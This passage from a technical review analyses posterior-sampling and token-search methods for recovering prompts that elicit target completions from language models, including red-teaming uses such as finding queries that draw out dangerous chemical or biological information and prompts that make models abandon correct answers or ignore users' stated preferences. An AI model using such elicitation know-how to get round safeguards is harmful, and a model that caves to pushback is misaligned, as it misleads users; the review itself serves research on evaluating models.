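| GCG-Reg | Far below, with almost no overlap | Overlaps substantially | Below |
| Markov chain | Not tested | Closest to the original questions | Slightly below |

Token search needed both the prior and the fluent start to get close to the chain. GCG's prompts stayed garbled with only the fluent start, and GCG-Reg, with only the prior, came last with the judge. Nando Tezoh and colleagues describe GCG-Reg with the fluent start as broadly comparable to the chain, which was slightly ahead on both measures, so sampling itself seems to account for only a small part of the 329 wins. The judge did not compare the chain with GCG-Reg from the same start, and the result would probably have been much closer.

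The recovered prompts seem to keep much of their starting wording. For "Roger Federer", GCG-Reg ended at "who won the world's defeating singles player in tennis?" and GD-PEZ at "who won the world's men singles player in tennis?", while the chain's prompt began "who won the world's best men's player". For both test questions whose answer is Sebastian Vettel, GD-PEZ ended at "who the most professional racing driver is in the world?" The chain's prompt in the table above is the same sentence with "current century" in place of "world". Methods this different are unlikely to arrive at the same odd phrasing independently, so the reverse model probably generated most of it.

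Nando Tezoh and colleagues do not report the obvious check, which is to score the reverse model's first question by itself. They plot the chain's average energy at each step, including the starting point, but energy combines likelihood and fluency, so the curve can't show which improved. The warm start is already fluent but may not make the answer very probable, so the chain presumably serves mainly to raise the likelihood without losing that fluency.

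Scoring fluency and likelihood separately for the first and final questions would settle this. If the first questions are already as fluent as the final ones, the reverse model supplied the fluency and the chain at most preserved it. If their likelihood is also about as high, the chain added almost nothing. A large gain in fluency during the run would be much better evidence for the explanation Nando Tezoh and colleagues prefer.

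### When a fluent start doesn't last

The evil-twins experiments come closer to this control, because Melamed and colleagues scored GPT-4's first guess separately from the prompts that the search produced from it. One of their original prompts was "When were atomic weapons first used?" GPT-4 suggested "Describe the first instance when atomic weapons were used", which is readable and has a KL divergence of 6.3 from the original. Search with a fluency penalty turned this into "createdhöokercussionгда when atomic weapons född used", which has a divergence of 0.7.

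This search started from fluent text and used a prior, but it still produced a garbled prompt. A weak prior doesn't explain this, because the fluency weight was 0.05, five times the weight that matches the posterior for 100 responses.

The garbled string can beat GPT-4's readable guess under the posterior because there is so much evidence. The drop in divergence means that each response became more probable by about 5.6 on a natural-log scale, which adds up to 560 over 100 responses. Twelve tokens drawn uniformly from the model's 32,000-token vocabulary would have a log-probability of about −124, so the garbled string could be far less probable than random tokens and still win. The original question beats both because it is fluent and raises the total log-probability of the responses by about another 70. The posterior therefore peaks at a natural prompt in this case, but a search or a chain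 that fails to find it will reach a higher posterior probability with gibberish than with a fluent near miss.

A short answer gives much less evidence, which would explain why GCG-Reg's prompts stayed fairly fluent. If a readable question gives "Roger Federer" a probability of 0.1, no other prompt can improve the log-likelihood by more than 2.3. One out-of-place token can easily lower the log-prior by more than that. For example, replacing a token that has a probability of 0.1 with one that has a probability of 0.00001 lowers it by 9.2.

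Zhou and Ou's results fall between these cases. A fluent start isn't always necessary, because their sampler got from random text to a readable Chinese instruction in the best of ten runs. A fixed opening phrase helped by making the model more likely to continue with an instruction. In their larger test, the sampler began from fluent instructions and often made them less readable. For example, "The instruction was to provide an output that describes the input in one word" became "The instruction was to find a sequence that predictions a target in one word". The sampler had a prior and a fluent start, but the prompt also had to fit six examples.

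Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026), in *ADAPT*, tested the effects of the starting text and the fluency penalty separately on a related problem, finding prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature of the model Gemma 2 2B. A feature is a direction in the network's hidden states that tends to respond to one pattern in text. Token searches that started from model-written text beat those that started from random tokens in 62% of comparisons. A fluency penalty only made strong activation harder to reach, and heavier penalties made the results worse.

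Three raters, one of them an author, then scored prompts for 60 features, in random order, on how clearly each prompt showed the pattern. Prompts from plain and penalised GCG got almost the same ratings, while those from ADAPT, the researchers' own method, did significantly better. ADAPT builds its first prompts from tokens to which the model assigns high probability, and chooses many later replacements the same way, but it differs from GCG in too many other respects for the ratings to show which change helped. The raters were also judging whether they could recognise a pattern, and a prompt can show a pattern clearly without being anything a person would write. The experiment is decent evidence that the starting prompts matter, but only weak evidence against the prior.

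### Whether sampling itself can help

Naturalness comes from the prior, not from sampling. Without a prior, even a perfect sampler would mostly draw garbled prompts, because they vastly outnumber readable ones with the same effect. Shi and colleagues added a fluency term to their Langevin sampler because its tokens could otherwise form a disfluent sentence.

If a sampler has not run for long enough, its proposals still affect the results. BayesPrompt's left-context proposals usually fit the beginning of the question, even when the edit is bad. GCG's candidates come from a gradient shortlist, which reflects grammar only if the objective does. In a short run, BayesPrompt's proposals could keep a prompt readable and make the prior look more effective than it is. BayesPrompt's comparison with GCG-Reg changes both the proposals and the sampling, so either could explain its small remaining advantage.

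### Natural by whose standard

In BayesPrompt, a natural prompt is one that resembles an NQ-Open question. Those questions are mostly in lower case without a question mark, such as "who has the maximum number of wimbledon singles title". The forward and reverse models both learned from NQ-Open's training questions, so they could easily have picked up this style. A request to write a poem about Wimbledon would score worse under this prior, although people often send chatbots requests like that.

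An off-the-shelf language model imitates real users poorly. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) trained models called UserLMs to write the user's side of a conversation instead of the assistant's, using about 344,000 real conversations from WildChat. They then measured how well different models predicted messages from other real users. They also had the models write opening messages and ran an AI-text detector on them.

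| Model | Perplexity of real messages, WildChat | Perplexity of real messages, PRISM | Detector's confidence that the model's messages are human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, base | 98.29 | 89.98 | – |
| Llama 3 8B, Instruct | 26.19 | 40.25 | 0.2% |
| UserLM-8b | 5.60 | 14.92 | 80.2% |

The detector scored real users' messages at 90.2%. Perplexities are more fairly compared on PRISM, a collection not used in training. At the average perplexities on PRISM, a 20-token message would be about 4 × 10¹⁵ times as probable under UserLM-8b as under the base model. Part of the gap may come from the base model's unfamiliarity with chat layout, since a smaller base model did better on both collections.

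Developers train instruct models to write complete, well-organised text, whereas real users leave out details and phrase things oddly. A posterior with an instruct model as its prior will therefore favour tidier prompts than most people type. A user model would be a better prior for working out what a chatbot user probably asked, though someone looking for a clear instruction to reuse might reasonably prefer the instruct model.

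What a model writes when left alone isn't a neutral prior either. Kwon and Zou (2026), in *What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?*, gave several models minimal openings with no topic. GPT-OSS wrote about programming 27.1% of the time and mathematics 24.6%. Llama's most common subject was literature, at 9.1%, and Qwen often produced multiple-choice questions. The models also often fell into repeating phrases. If y is the single letter "C", a Qwen prior would put more of the posterior on multiple-choice questions than a Llama prior would, regardless of where the letter came from.

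Repetition can give nonsense the low perplexity of fluent text. In *Hacking Generative Perplexity*, Franca and Tong (2026) wrote a program that repeatedly lists the 400 most common tokens in a collection of web pages, in order of frequency. Its output had a perplexity of 19.6, close to the 17.1 of real web text. On another collection, a repeating list of 64 tokens scored 29.4 and real text scored 56.9, so by this measure the list was more fluent than human writing. The scoring model can probably predict the list once it starts to repeat. A ten-token question is too short for much repetition, but a sampler that recovers page-long prompts could drift towards repetitive text that has high probability under its prior.

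### When the posterior favours odd prompts

Even a prior that matches real prompts perfectly doesn't guarantee a natural posterior sample. If fluent prompts hold 99.9% of the prior but almost never produce the target completion, most of the posterior can still fall on non-fluent prompts that produce it far more often.

| | Prior | Average likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
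| Fluent prompts | 0.999 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 9% |
| Garbled prompts | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.00001 | 91% |

A perfect sampler would return a garbled prompt about nine times in ten, because the likelihood ratio of 10,000 to 1 in favour of garbled prompts outweighs the prior odds of 999 to 1 in favour of fluent ones. If fluent prompts produced y one time in ten instead, garbled prompts would have only about 0.01% of the posterior.

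The figures are invented, and 0.1% is too high for pure gibberish. Denamganaï and Subr's ten-token prompts for the 3B model had perplexities of at least 1.7 million, so each has a prior probability of at most about 10⁻⁶². That model's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows about 10⁵¹ ten-token strings. All ten-token strings that improbable therefore have a combined prior probability of at most about 10⁻¹¹, and only a small fraction of them would produce any given y. The prompts that dominate the posterior for an unlikely completion are more likely to be mildly odd, such as a strange piece of role play, a half-copied passage or a request to repeat the text.

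*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gives some evidence that a few unusual prompts can dominate the posterior. The researchers had a language model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and estimated how likely each query was to make a target model give harmful information. Much of the total risk often came from the few queries with the highest probabilities. As an invented example, suppose that 100,000 queries are equally common, that one of them produces the harmful answer once in 20 tries, and that each of the others produces it once in 100 million. If the answer appears, there is a 98% chance that it came from that one query. The queries in the study were all readable, because a language model wrote them, so the results support the idea that the posterior concentrates on exceptional prompts but not that those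 prompts are garbled.

Posterior sampling gives natural prompts on average for completions that the model ordinarily writes. If a prompt is drawn from the prior and the model samples a completion for it, that prompt is an exact posterior sample for that completion. Over many such completions, fresh posterior samples therefore have the same distribution as the original prompts. If 99.9% of the original prompts are fluent, so are 99.9% of the samples. The completion in the table doesn't contradict this, since only about one prompt in 90,000 would lead to it. The average doesn't guarantee natural prompts for the rare completions that interest red-teamers.

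### An experiment to separate the causes

A direct test would vary the objective (with or without the prior), the start (random tokens or a question from the reverse model) and the procedure (search or sampling). Nando Tezoh and colleagues' runs with GCG, GCG-Reg and the chain cover five of the eight combinations. They did not run the chain from random tokens with the prior, or from either start without it. The reverse model's unedited question should be a ninth condition.

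A comparison meant to isolate the effect of sampling should give the search and the chain the same proposals and the same number of model evaluations. One could run BayesPrompt's program but accept every edit that lowers the energy and reject all others. Any remaining difference between this search and the chain would come from sampling.

The missing runs would test the other two explanations. If a chain with the prior starts from random tokens and reaches the usual fluency, the warm start only saves time. If it still produces gibberish after a very long run, the warm start is essential in practice. A chain that starts from a fluent question but has no prior should gradually drift into gibberish, because its acceptance rule would correct for the language model's preference for likely tokens and nothing else would favor fluent prompts. If its prompts stayed readable, the chain had probably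 hardly moved, which one could check by counting the tokens that differ from the starting question.

Researchers should measure fluency with a different model from the one that supplies the prior, and show judges the prompts in random order without method names. They should also keep every final prompt, not just the best of several runs, and record how often the target model produces y.

The choice of target completions matters as much as these controls. One set should contain the model's own randomly sampled answers to prompts drawn from the prior. For these, a correct sampler should recover prompts that are, on the whole, as fluent as the originals. Another set should contain completions that the model very rarely writes. For these, the posterior may well favour odd prompts, so if a chain keeps returning well-formed questions, it could still be influenced by its starting point rather than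 sampling from the posterior.

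## Whether the samplers reach the posterior

These samplers are guaranteed to reach the posterior only with an infinitely long chain, infinitely many particles or a training loss at its minimum. Every real run falls short of these conditions, and its output may not show by how much.

### Failures that look like success

Suppose half of the posterior for "Roger Federer" consists of questions about tennis and half of questions about people born in Basel, and a chain crosses between the two groups about once in a million steps. A run of 10,000 steps that starts among the tennis questions has a 99% chance of staying there. Its energy settles and its wording keeps changing, so it appears to be sampling well, but the estimated share of tennis questions is 100% instead of 50%. Zhou and Ou's single chain, which never left the first line of Li Bai's poem, had the same problem on a small scale.

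In sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), the particles may all descend from one early particle. Even when all K weights are equal, resampling gives any two particles the same parent with probability 1/K. With 50 particles and resampling after every token, two finished 100-token prompts have no common ancestor only about 13% of the time, and unequal weights make this rarer. The effective sample size computed from the weights doesn't reveal the problem, because it returns to K after each resampling, even if all K particles are copies of one prompt.

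A trained sampler can leave out a whole group of prompts. If an investigator generates only the "repeat after me" half of the posterior, as in the earlier example, its variational objective levels off at log 2 below the maximum. That maximum is log p(y), which is unknown, so the training curve looks the same as that of a successful run. Li and colleagues' investigators would miss the posterior even with perfect training, because the weights in their objective move its optimum away from the posterior.

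### BayesPrompt's convergence curves

Nando Tezoh and colleagues base their case for convergence on two measurements, each averaged over the 371 test questions. The energy plateaus at about the same value whether the left-context model or the reverse model generates the proposals, and the acceptance rate settles near 0.02 for both. They conclude that the sampler is "well-mixed".

The matching energies are evidence that the acceptance rule is working. The two kinds of proposal need different corrections, and a mistake in either would probably have made the curves level off at different energies. But both sets of chains started from the reverse model's questions, so their energies would also match if neither set had moved far.

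An average over 371 questions can also stay flat while individual chains are still rising or falling. And energy is a poor indicator of subject matter. If the tennis and Basel questions have similar energies, a chain stuck in one group has much the same energy curve as a chain that visits both.

The acceptance rate is even harder to interpret. Nando Tezoh and colleagues attribute the low rate to chains starting in high-probability regions and therefore making only small, precise changes. Left-context proposals that clash with the words after them would produce the same rate. Even a high rate wouldn't show that a chain mixes well, since its moves could be tiny, and a chain that accepts 2% can mix well if each accepted move brings a completely new question.

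Each BayesPrompt move changes only one or two tokens. If each accepted edit replaced one randomly chosen token of a ten-token question, changing every token at least once would take about 29 accepted edits on average. At an acceptance rate of 0.02, that is nearly 1,500 steps, and the result might still be a question about tennis.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues keep only the last prompt of each chain. A single prompt can't show how the posterior divides between tennis and Basel, so the experiments don't test the claim that the method gives a probability distribution over questions.

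### Scattered starts and effective sample size

A more informative check is to run several chains for the same answer from very different prompts, such as a question about tennis, a question about Basel and a string of random tokens. If the chains have mixed, their later prompts should be statistically alike. A standard measure of this, for long chains, is

R̂ = √((W + B) / W)

where W is the average variance within a chain of some quantity, such as prompt length, and B is the variance of the chains' averages. Suppose two chains average 8 tokens and two average 14, with a variance of 4 inside each chain. Then B is 12 and R̂ is 2, far above the value near 1 that well-mixed chains give. One should compute R̂ for several quantities, including the subject of the prompt, because chains in different groups can agree on length or energy.

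The number of independent draws that a chain is worth is also called its effective sample size, though the formula differs from the one for weighted particles:

ESS = n / (1 + 2 × (ρ₁ + ρ₂ + ρ₃ + …))

Here n is the number of steps and ρₖ is the correlation between values k steps apart. At an acceptance rate of 0.02, 10,000 steps would be equivalent to only about 100 independent draws, even if every edit that BayesPrompt accepted produced an entirely new question. With edits of one or two tokens, the number is smaller.

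A chain stuck in one group of prompts can still have a large effective sample size, because the correlations between its samples reflect only how fast it moves within that group. Effective sample size is therefore useful only alongside chains started from scattered points. Nando Tezoh and colleagues don't report effective sample sizes, scattered starts, or repeated chains for the same answer.

### Exact samples from simulated answers

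Scattered starts can all miss the same group of prompts. A stronger test obtains posterior samples without using a sampler at all. As the last section noted, a prompt drawn from the prior is an exact posterior sample for the completion that the model then writes at random. This follows from Bayes' rule:

p(x) × p(y|x) = p(y) × p(x|y)

The right-hand side describes the same pairs of prompt and completion, but with y drawn first and then x from the posterior. Zhao and colleagues call this way of getting exact samples the bidirectional Monte Carlo trick, after earlier work by Roger Grosse and others.

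One could test the sampler by running two chains for each of many completions, one started from the original prompt and the other from a question generated by the reverse model. Both chains would condition only on the completion. Across the completions, the chains started from the original prompts follow the right distribution from the first step. If the other chains, as a group, still differ from them after 5,000 steps, in average energy or any other respect, then 5,000 steps are not enough.

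The same samples can test any method that returns prompts. Suppose a sampler returns nine independent prompts for each completion. If the sampler is correct, the original prompt is a tenth draw from the same distribution, so it should have the lowest energy of the ten about 10% of the time. A rate of 40% would suggest the sampler's prompts are not probable enough, as when a chain stops too early, while 1% would suggest it favours unusually probable prompts, as a search would.

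BayesPrompt's main comparison, between the chain's prompts and the original questions, comes close to this test. The answers are slightly less probable given the chain's prompts, and their probabilities vary less. However, the answers come from the NQ-Open dataset, not the model. The differences could therefore come from the sampler, or from a mismatch between the model's distribution of questions for a given answer and the dataset's. Sampling questions from exactly the prior that the chain uses, and then sampling their answers from the model, would remove the second explanation. Because BayesPrompt's prior has no end marker, this would first require a rule for where a question stops.

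### Bounding the error from both sides

Zhao and colleagues use exact samples to quantify a sampler's error. Importance sampling and SMC both estimate p(y) from their weights, and over many runs the estimates average exactly p(y). The average of their logarithms is a lower bound on log p(y), because taking the logarithm exaggerates underestimates and shrinks overestimates.

The upper bound comes from placing one exact posterior sample among the K candidates and drawing the other K − 1 in the usual way. In SMC, the beginning of the exact sample must also be kept at every resampling step. The exact sample tends to have a high weight, so the log estimate is too high on average.

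In the "Paris" example, with the prior as the proposal, each weight is a likelihood. With one candidate, the lower bound is the average log-likelihood over the prior, −1.04, and the upper bound is the average over the posterior, −0.86. These correspond to probabilities of 0.35 and 0.42, which bracket the true value of 0.3875. With two candidates, the bounds tighten to 0.37 and 0.40.

The gap between the log bounds is 0.18 with one candidate and 0.09 with two. It is at least the sum of the KL divergences, in both directions, between the sampler's output distribution and the posterior. A small gap therefore shows that the two distributions are close, even though nobody can compute the probability that SMC returns a particular prompt. The gap can be wide even when they are close, because it also includes errors in the candidates that the sampler discards.

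A trained sampler does give the probability q(x) of each text it writes, so one can use the bounds to fill in the missing log p(y) and estimate each divergence separately. Zhao and colleagues did this for the story-middle task described earlier and for two others. One used stories from TinyStories-33M, weighted by a classifier's probability that the story was toxic. The other used GPT-2 Medium's continuations of "I bought this", weighted by a classifier's probability that the text was a one-star review. They drew exact samples by generating texts normally and keeping each with the probability that the classifier gave it.

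As before, "missed" measures the probable text that a method leaves out, and "misplaced" the improbable text that it writes.

| Method | Missed, toxic stories | Misplaced, toxic stories | Missed, reviews | Misplaced, reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive twists | 1.07 | 1.11 | 0.47 | 0.55 |
| RL twists | 1.42 | 1.52 | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| SIXO twists | 1.98 | 1.71 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| FUDGE twists | 2.00 | 3.24 | 0.77 | 1.01 |
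| DPG | 1.12 | 1.09 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| PPO | 1.32 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 1.04 |

On toxic stories, PPO misplaced the least text but missed more than contrastive twists or DPG did. A sampler that drops modes would be expected to show this pattern, and looking only at PPO's own stories would have made it seem the best method. On the 15-token story middles, PPO ranked second of the six methods on misplaced text and fourth on missed text.

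The ranking of the methods depends on whether exact samples are available for training. Contrastive twists did well on these two tasks, where the methods had to learn from approximate samples. Zhao and colleagues recommend DPG when exact samples are available, as they were for story middles. Every method had far larger errors on the 15-token story middles than on these two tasks. Since story middles are the closest of the three tasks to prompt inversion, low divergences on the other two are weak evidence that the methods would sample prompts accurately.

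The test has limited power to detect small omissions. If a sampler never produces a group of prompts that has 5% of the posterior probability, only about one exact sample in 20 will come from that group, so measuring the omission well would take hundreds of simulated completions.

### Completions that the model almost never writes

Simulated answers help with a completion chosen in advance only if the model happens to produce it. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) states that an event with probability µ turns up about once in 1/µ ordinary runs. The sentence in the earlier octopus example had a probability of about one in 10,000, so collecting a hundred exact samples would take about a million runs. For a particular paragraph with a probability of 10⁻⁴⁰, collecting even one would take about 10⁴⁰ runs, which is infeasible.

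Without an exact sample, we can compute only the lower bound. A sampler that finds only a tenth of the posterior will tend to underestimate log p(y) by 2.3, and repeated runs may agree closely on the low estimate. Zhao and colleagues strengthened the preference for toxicity so much that they could draw no exact samples, and for that target they could show only an example story.

One can still test the sampler on simulated completions similar to the chosen one in length and subject. Good results are encouraging, but a completion that the model almost never writes may have a very different posterior, with odd prompts instead of ordinary questions.

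### Rare tokens checked by brute force

When the output is a single token, researchers with enough compute can check the sampler directly. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center tested transformers with one, two and four layers. They defined eight distributions over inputs, such as strings of hexadecimal characters, fragments of Python code and lists of the form "A for American R for Return". Each input token was independent of the others, and the model always chose its most probable next token. The task was to estimate how often a random input would make the model choose a given rare token.

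They found the true frequencies by running each model on about 4.3 billion (2³²) random inputs per distribution. They then selected up to 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 66,000 (2¹⁶) inputs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

One of the methods was a Metropolis–Hastings walk through the inputs. It picks a position at random and computes the gradient of the target token's logit, M(x). It then draws a replacement token that is both likely under the input distribution and favoured by the gradient. The walk's long-run distribution is proportional to

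p(x) × exp(M(x) / T)

where T is a temperature. This is a softened version of the posterior, which would contain only inputs that actually produce the token. The method then corrects for the difference by reweighting the inputs, as in importance sampling.

Wu and Hilton ran 32 independent walks from random inputs, scattered starts that BayesPrompt's experiment lacked. They discarded the first 1,024 steps of each walk and recorded the next 2,048, which gave 65,536 inputs in all. Including the discarded steps, the walks used about one and a half times the nominal budget.

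The table expresses the root-mean-square errors in log-probability as factors, so a value of 5.3 means that a typical estimate was about 5.3 times too high or too low. "Activation extrapolation" is the better of two methods that do not search for inputs. It splits the model's final activations into two parts, treats the parts as independent and recombines them to predict rare outputs.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
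|---|---|---|---|
| The same guess for every token | 12.7 | 13.7 | 14.0 |
| Activation extrapolation | 7.1 | 9.2 | 9.3 |
| Importance sampling with independent tokens | 4.4 | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Metropolis–Hastings walk | 6.1 | 5.9 | 5.3 |

The walk did best on the largest model, probably because the walk can find combinations of tokens that work together. Its accuracy varied a lot by distribution. On the four-layer model, it was typically off by a factor of 2.7 on the "A for American" lists and by a factor of 10.5 on strings of capitalised Python words.

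These figures overstate the accuracy of every method. Many of the raw estimates were exactly zero, which has no logarithm, so Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object that nobody would have those true probabilities in practice. They propose an error score that stays finite when an estimate is zero, and report that methods that search for inputs that produce a token often find none for the rarest tokens.

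An estimate of zero means that none of the recorded inputs produced the token. The walks may never have come near an input that does, or the softened target may have given such inputs too little weight to appear. Either way, the sampler would have had no prompts to return. An accurate estimate is weaker evidence of success than a zero is of failure, because a sampler can get the total about right and still return inputs in the wrong proportions.

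The brute-force runs could settle that too, although Wu and Hilton compared only the totals. Every random input that produced the target token is an exact posterior sample for that token. A token with a probability of one in a million would have about 4,300 of these samples, enough for a detailed comparison with the inputs from the walks. A token with a probability of one in a billion would have only about four, so even the brute-force estimate used as the true probability is uncertain by about half.

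Parulekar and Liu also tested a new method that searches among activations instead of inputs. It raises a threshold in stages, keeps the activations that come closest to producing the token and varies them with corrected Langevin steps. When the score treated overestimates and underestimates alike, this method beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and did about as well on the two-layer one. When the score penalised underestimates heavily, activation extrapolation could do better because it tends to overestimate. Neither method samples prompts, since an activation doesn't come with an input that produces it.

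Most other recent work fixes the prompt and samples rare outputs. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that, for most queries in a set of harmful requests, importance sampling with 1,000 samples gave estimates that agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use the model's internal activations to repeatedly shift the sampling budget towards output beginnings that seem likely to lead to the rare event. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) edits completions with an accept-or-reject chain like BayesPrompt's. These methods could be adapted to prompts, but their accuracy on outputs doesn't show how well they would sample prompts.

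### Outputs that no sampler can invert

If one-way functions exist, as modern cryptography assumes, then some models have no efficient posterior sampler. A one-way function f is easy to compute, but given f(s) for a random string s, every efficient algorithm almost always fails to find an input that produces it. Suppose a target model reads a random string s and answers with f(s). Every posterior sample for that answer is an input that produces it, so an efficient posterior sampler would invert f.

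*On the Computability of Conditional Probability* (Ackerman, Freer and Roy, 2010) traces this result to a theory of easily sampled distributions in *On the Theory of Average Case Complexity* (Ben-David, Chor and colleagues, 1989). *Diffusion Posterior Sampling is Computationally Intractable* (Gupta, Jalal and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It proves that if one-way functions exist, posterior sampling can take more than polynomial time even when ordinary sampling is fast. This includes SMC, because the number of particles it needs also grows faster than any polynomial.

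Under the stronger assumption that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert, they show that rejection sampling, which draws from the prior until a sample matches, is close to optimal in the worst case. A model doesn't have to be unusual to be this hard to invert, because shallow circuits can compute many of the functions that cryptographers believe to be one-way.

Exact samples are still easy to get here, because drawing s and computing f(s) gives a correct prompt for that answer. The test from simulated answers would therefore work perfectly, and every efficient sampler would fail it. Knowing p(y) does not help find a prompt for y either. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code. The probability of a given code is easy to estimate by treating the codes as random, but finding an input that produces it is infeasible.

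*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) uses a more familiar example. Picking two large random primes and multiplying them is easy, but sampling the primes given their product means factoring it. A chat model would also output the product if the prompt were "Repeat this number" followed by the product, and a sampler could find that prompt easily. But if requests to multiply the two primes made up a substantial share of the posterior, no efficient sampler could include them, assuming that factoring is hard. It would return valid prompts, and nothing in them would show that a mode was missing.

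Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove related limits for models that generate text from left to right. They consider a model that generates m random bits, then stops immediately if the bits satisfy a given logical formula and otherwise generates one more symbol before stopping. If x is the string of bits and y is the immediate stop, p(y) is the number of solutions to the formula divided by 2ᵐ. Computing p(y) exactly therefore means counting the solutions, which is at least as hard as any problem in the class #P. They extend the result to filling a gap before a fixed ending, which is the form prompt inversion takes.

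Approximate sampling does not avoid the difficulty in this example, because any posterior sample is a solution to the formula. This result concerns the hardest formulas, whereas the argument from one-way functions applies to typical outputs of the model. That argument also has a near-converse. *How Not to Build Microcrypt* (2026) states a version for quantum computers, which it credits to Impagliazzo and Luby (1989). If no one-way function resists quantum attack, then for any pair that is easy to generate, a quantum algorithm can sample one half given the other with arbitrarily small average error, at least for infinitely many input lengths.

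An input one character away from the right one gives an unrelated hash, so a chain trying to invert a hash gets no signal that it is close. With an ordinary question, mentioning tennis already makes "Roger Federer" a more probable answer, and adding "Wimbledon" raises the probability further. Edits, gradients and twist functions all depend on such partial progress, and none of the hardness results rules it out for everyday text.

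## What sampling costs and when it is worth it

Even a sampler that reaches the posterior may take too long to be useful. One way to compare methods is to count how often each one queries the target model. In *Eliciting Behaviors in Multi-Turn Conversations*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) count one query each time the model either writes a new answer or computes probabilities for a given text. This count is a rough measure of running time, because scoring a short answer takes one pass through the network, while writing 20,000 tokens takes 20,000 sequential passes.

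### The cost of one target

In its main test, BayesPO ran eight chains for 1,000 rounds and updated 20 prompt positions per chain in each round, or 160,000 token updates per task. Each update takes a forward and a backward pass on the current prompt and another forward pass on the candidate prompt, and every pass covers six examples. Zhou and Ou say BayesPO takes about ten times as long to run as APE, the method whose prompts it refines. APE only generates and scores candidate prompts, so it needs no backward passes.

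Seven of the eight chains run at higher temperatures, so only 20,000 of the updates belong to the chain that samples from the posterior. Zhou and Ou consider sampling worthwhile only when people will reuse the prompt many times, when the prompt must be very reliable, or when a good starting prompt still contains a local mistake.

A chain like BayesPrompt's needs no gradients, so each step takes less compute. But it needs nearly 1,500 steps to change every token of a ten-token question, by the last section's estimate. Drawing two hundred roughly independent prompts would then take about 300,000 steps, and more if the chain tends to stay on its first subject.

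The compute needed for sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) depends mainly on the number of particles. With 500 particles, the sampler generates 500 prompts and scores the target completion after each. If each run gives only one independent prompt, getting 200 independent prompts takes 200 runs, or 100,000 particles, plus the compute to train the twists.

Token search can be just as expensive. A search that tries 512 single-token swaps at each of 500 steps scores 256,000 candidates.

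| Method | Work for one target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Denamganaï and Subr's gradient search | 2,048 rounds of adjustment | One prompt |
| Token search, 500 steps of 512 swaps | 256,000 scored candidates | One prompt |
| BayesPO | 160,000 token updates | The lowest-energy prompt found |
| Token-editing chain | About 1,500 steps per fresh prompt | Roughly independent prompts, if the chain mixes |
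| SMC with 500 particles | 500 prompts written and scored | One independent prompt, or a few |

The rows are not directly comparable, because only some steps include a backward pass. The methods also differ in how much work they can do in parallel. A search can score its 512 swaps together, and SMC can extend all its particles together, but each chain in BayesPO must make its 20,000 updates one after another.

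Sampling a single prompt doesn't have to take more compute than searching for one. Sampling takes a lot of compute when one needs hundreds of independent prompts, or evidence that the chain has mixed.

### When training pays for itself

Li and colleagues do most of the computation in advance, when they train their investigator. In their main test, they collected a million pairs of prompts and answers, then ran four rounds of further training on 25,000 other targets, with five candidate prompts for each. If every round used all the targets, the target model scored 500,000 candidates, which brings the total to about 1.5 million queries, including those used to collect the pairs. Each new target then takes only 25 draws. All their experiments ran on one machine with eight GPUs.

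Let T be the cost of training, a the cost per target afterwards, and c the cost per target of a method that starts afresh each time. The trained sampler is cheaper overall when the number of targets N satisfies

N > T / (c − a)

With T at 1.5 million and a at 25, the investigator breaks even after ten targets against a method that takes 160,000 queries per target, and after about 740 against one that takes 2,048. These figures leave out the work of training the investigator's own network, which raises the break-even point, and the other method's backward passes, which lower it. A new target model may also require new training, which resets the count of targets to zero.

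A smaller investigator needs less compute. Li and colleagues tested a 1-billion-parameter investigator against an 8-billion-parameter target, on a set of strings that a model should refuse to write. It succeeded 100% of the time, compared with 99% for an 8-billion-parameter investigator. On another set, the smaller investigator succeeded only 84% of the time, compared with 100% for the larger one.

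Huang and colleagues compared the two approaches, though they searched for kinds of behaviour instead of exact texts. Their "online" method uses reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter model to write prompts for one objective. Their "offline" method is the supervised inversion described earlier, trained on 140,000 real conversations for each target model. The online method needed a few thousand queries per objective, and the offline method needed 10 to 100 times as much data. Since all objectives can share the offline data, Huang and colleagues suggest that the offline method could become more efficient above about 100 objectives. The formula gives a similar threshold, since T/c is 10 to 100.

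The formula assumes that both methods work equally well, but here they did not. When the objective was to make a model abandon a correct answer after the user disputed it, the online method succeeded 45% of the time on average across five target models, and the offline method 10%. When the objective was to make a model ignore a preference the user had stated earlier, such as a dietary restriction, the online method succeeded 19% of the time and the offline method never did. It is therefore fairer to compare the methods by the resources used per success than per query.

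The offline method gave more varied prompts than the online method, which tended to settle on one pattern, such as quoting an answer the model had supposedly just given and insisting it was wrong. Huang and colleagues had left out the penalty that usually keeps such a model close to its starting distribution. With no prior and no reward for variety, the online training amounts to a search for prompts that score well.

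### How many draws are enough

If each independent draw succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n draws is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For that chance to reach 95%,

n ≥ log 0.05 / log(1 − p)

which is about 3/p when p is small. Measuring p takes far more draws than seeing one success. For a standard error of a tenth of p, one needs (1 − p) / (0.01 × p) draws.

| Success rate per draw | Draws for a 95% chance of one success | Draws for a standard error of a tenth of the rate |
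|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 900 |
| 1% | 299 | 9,900 |
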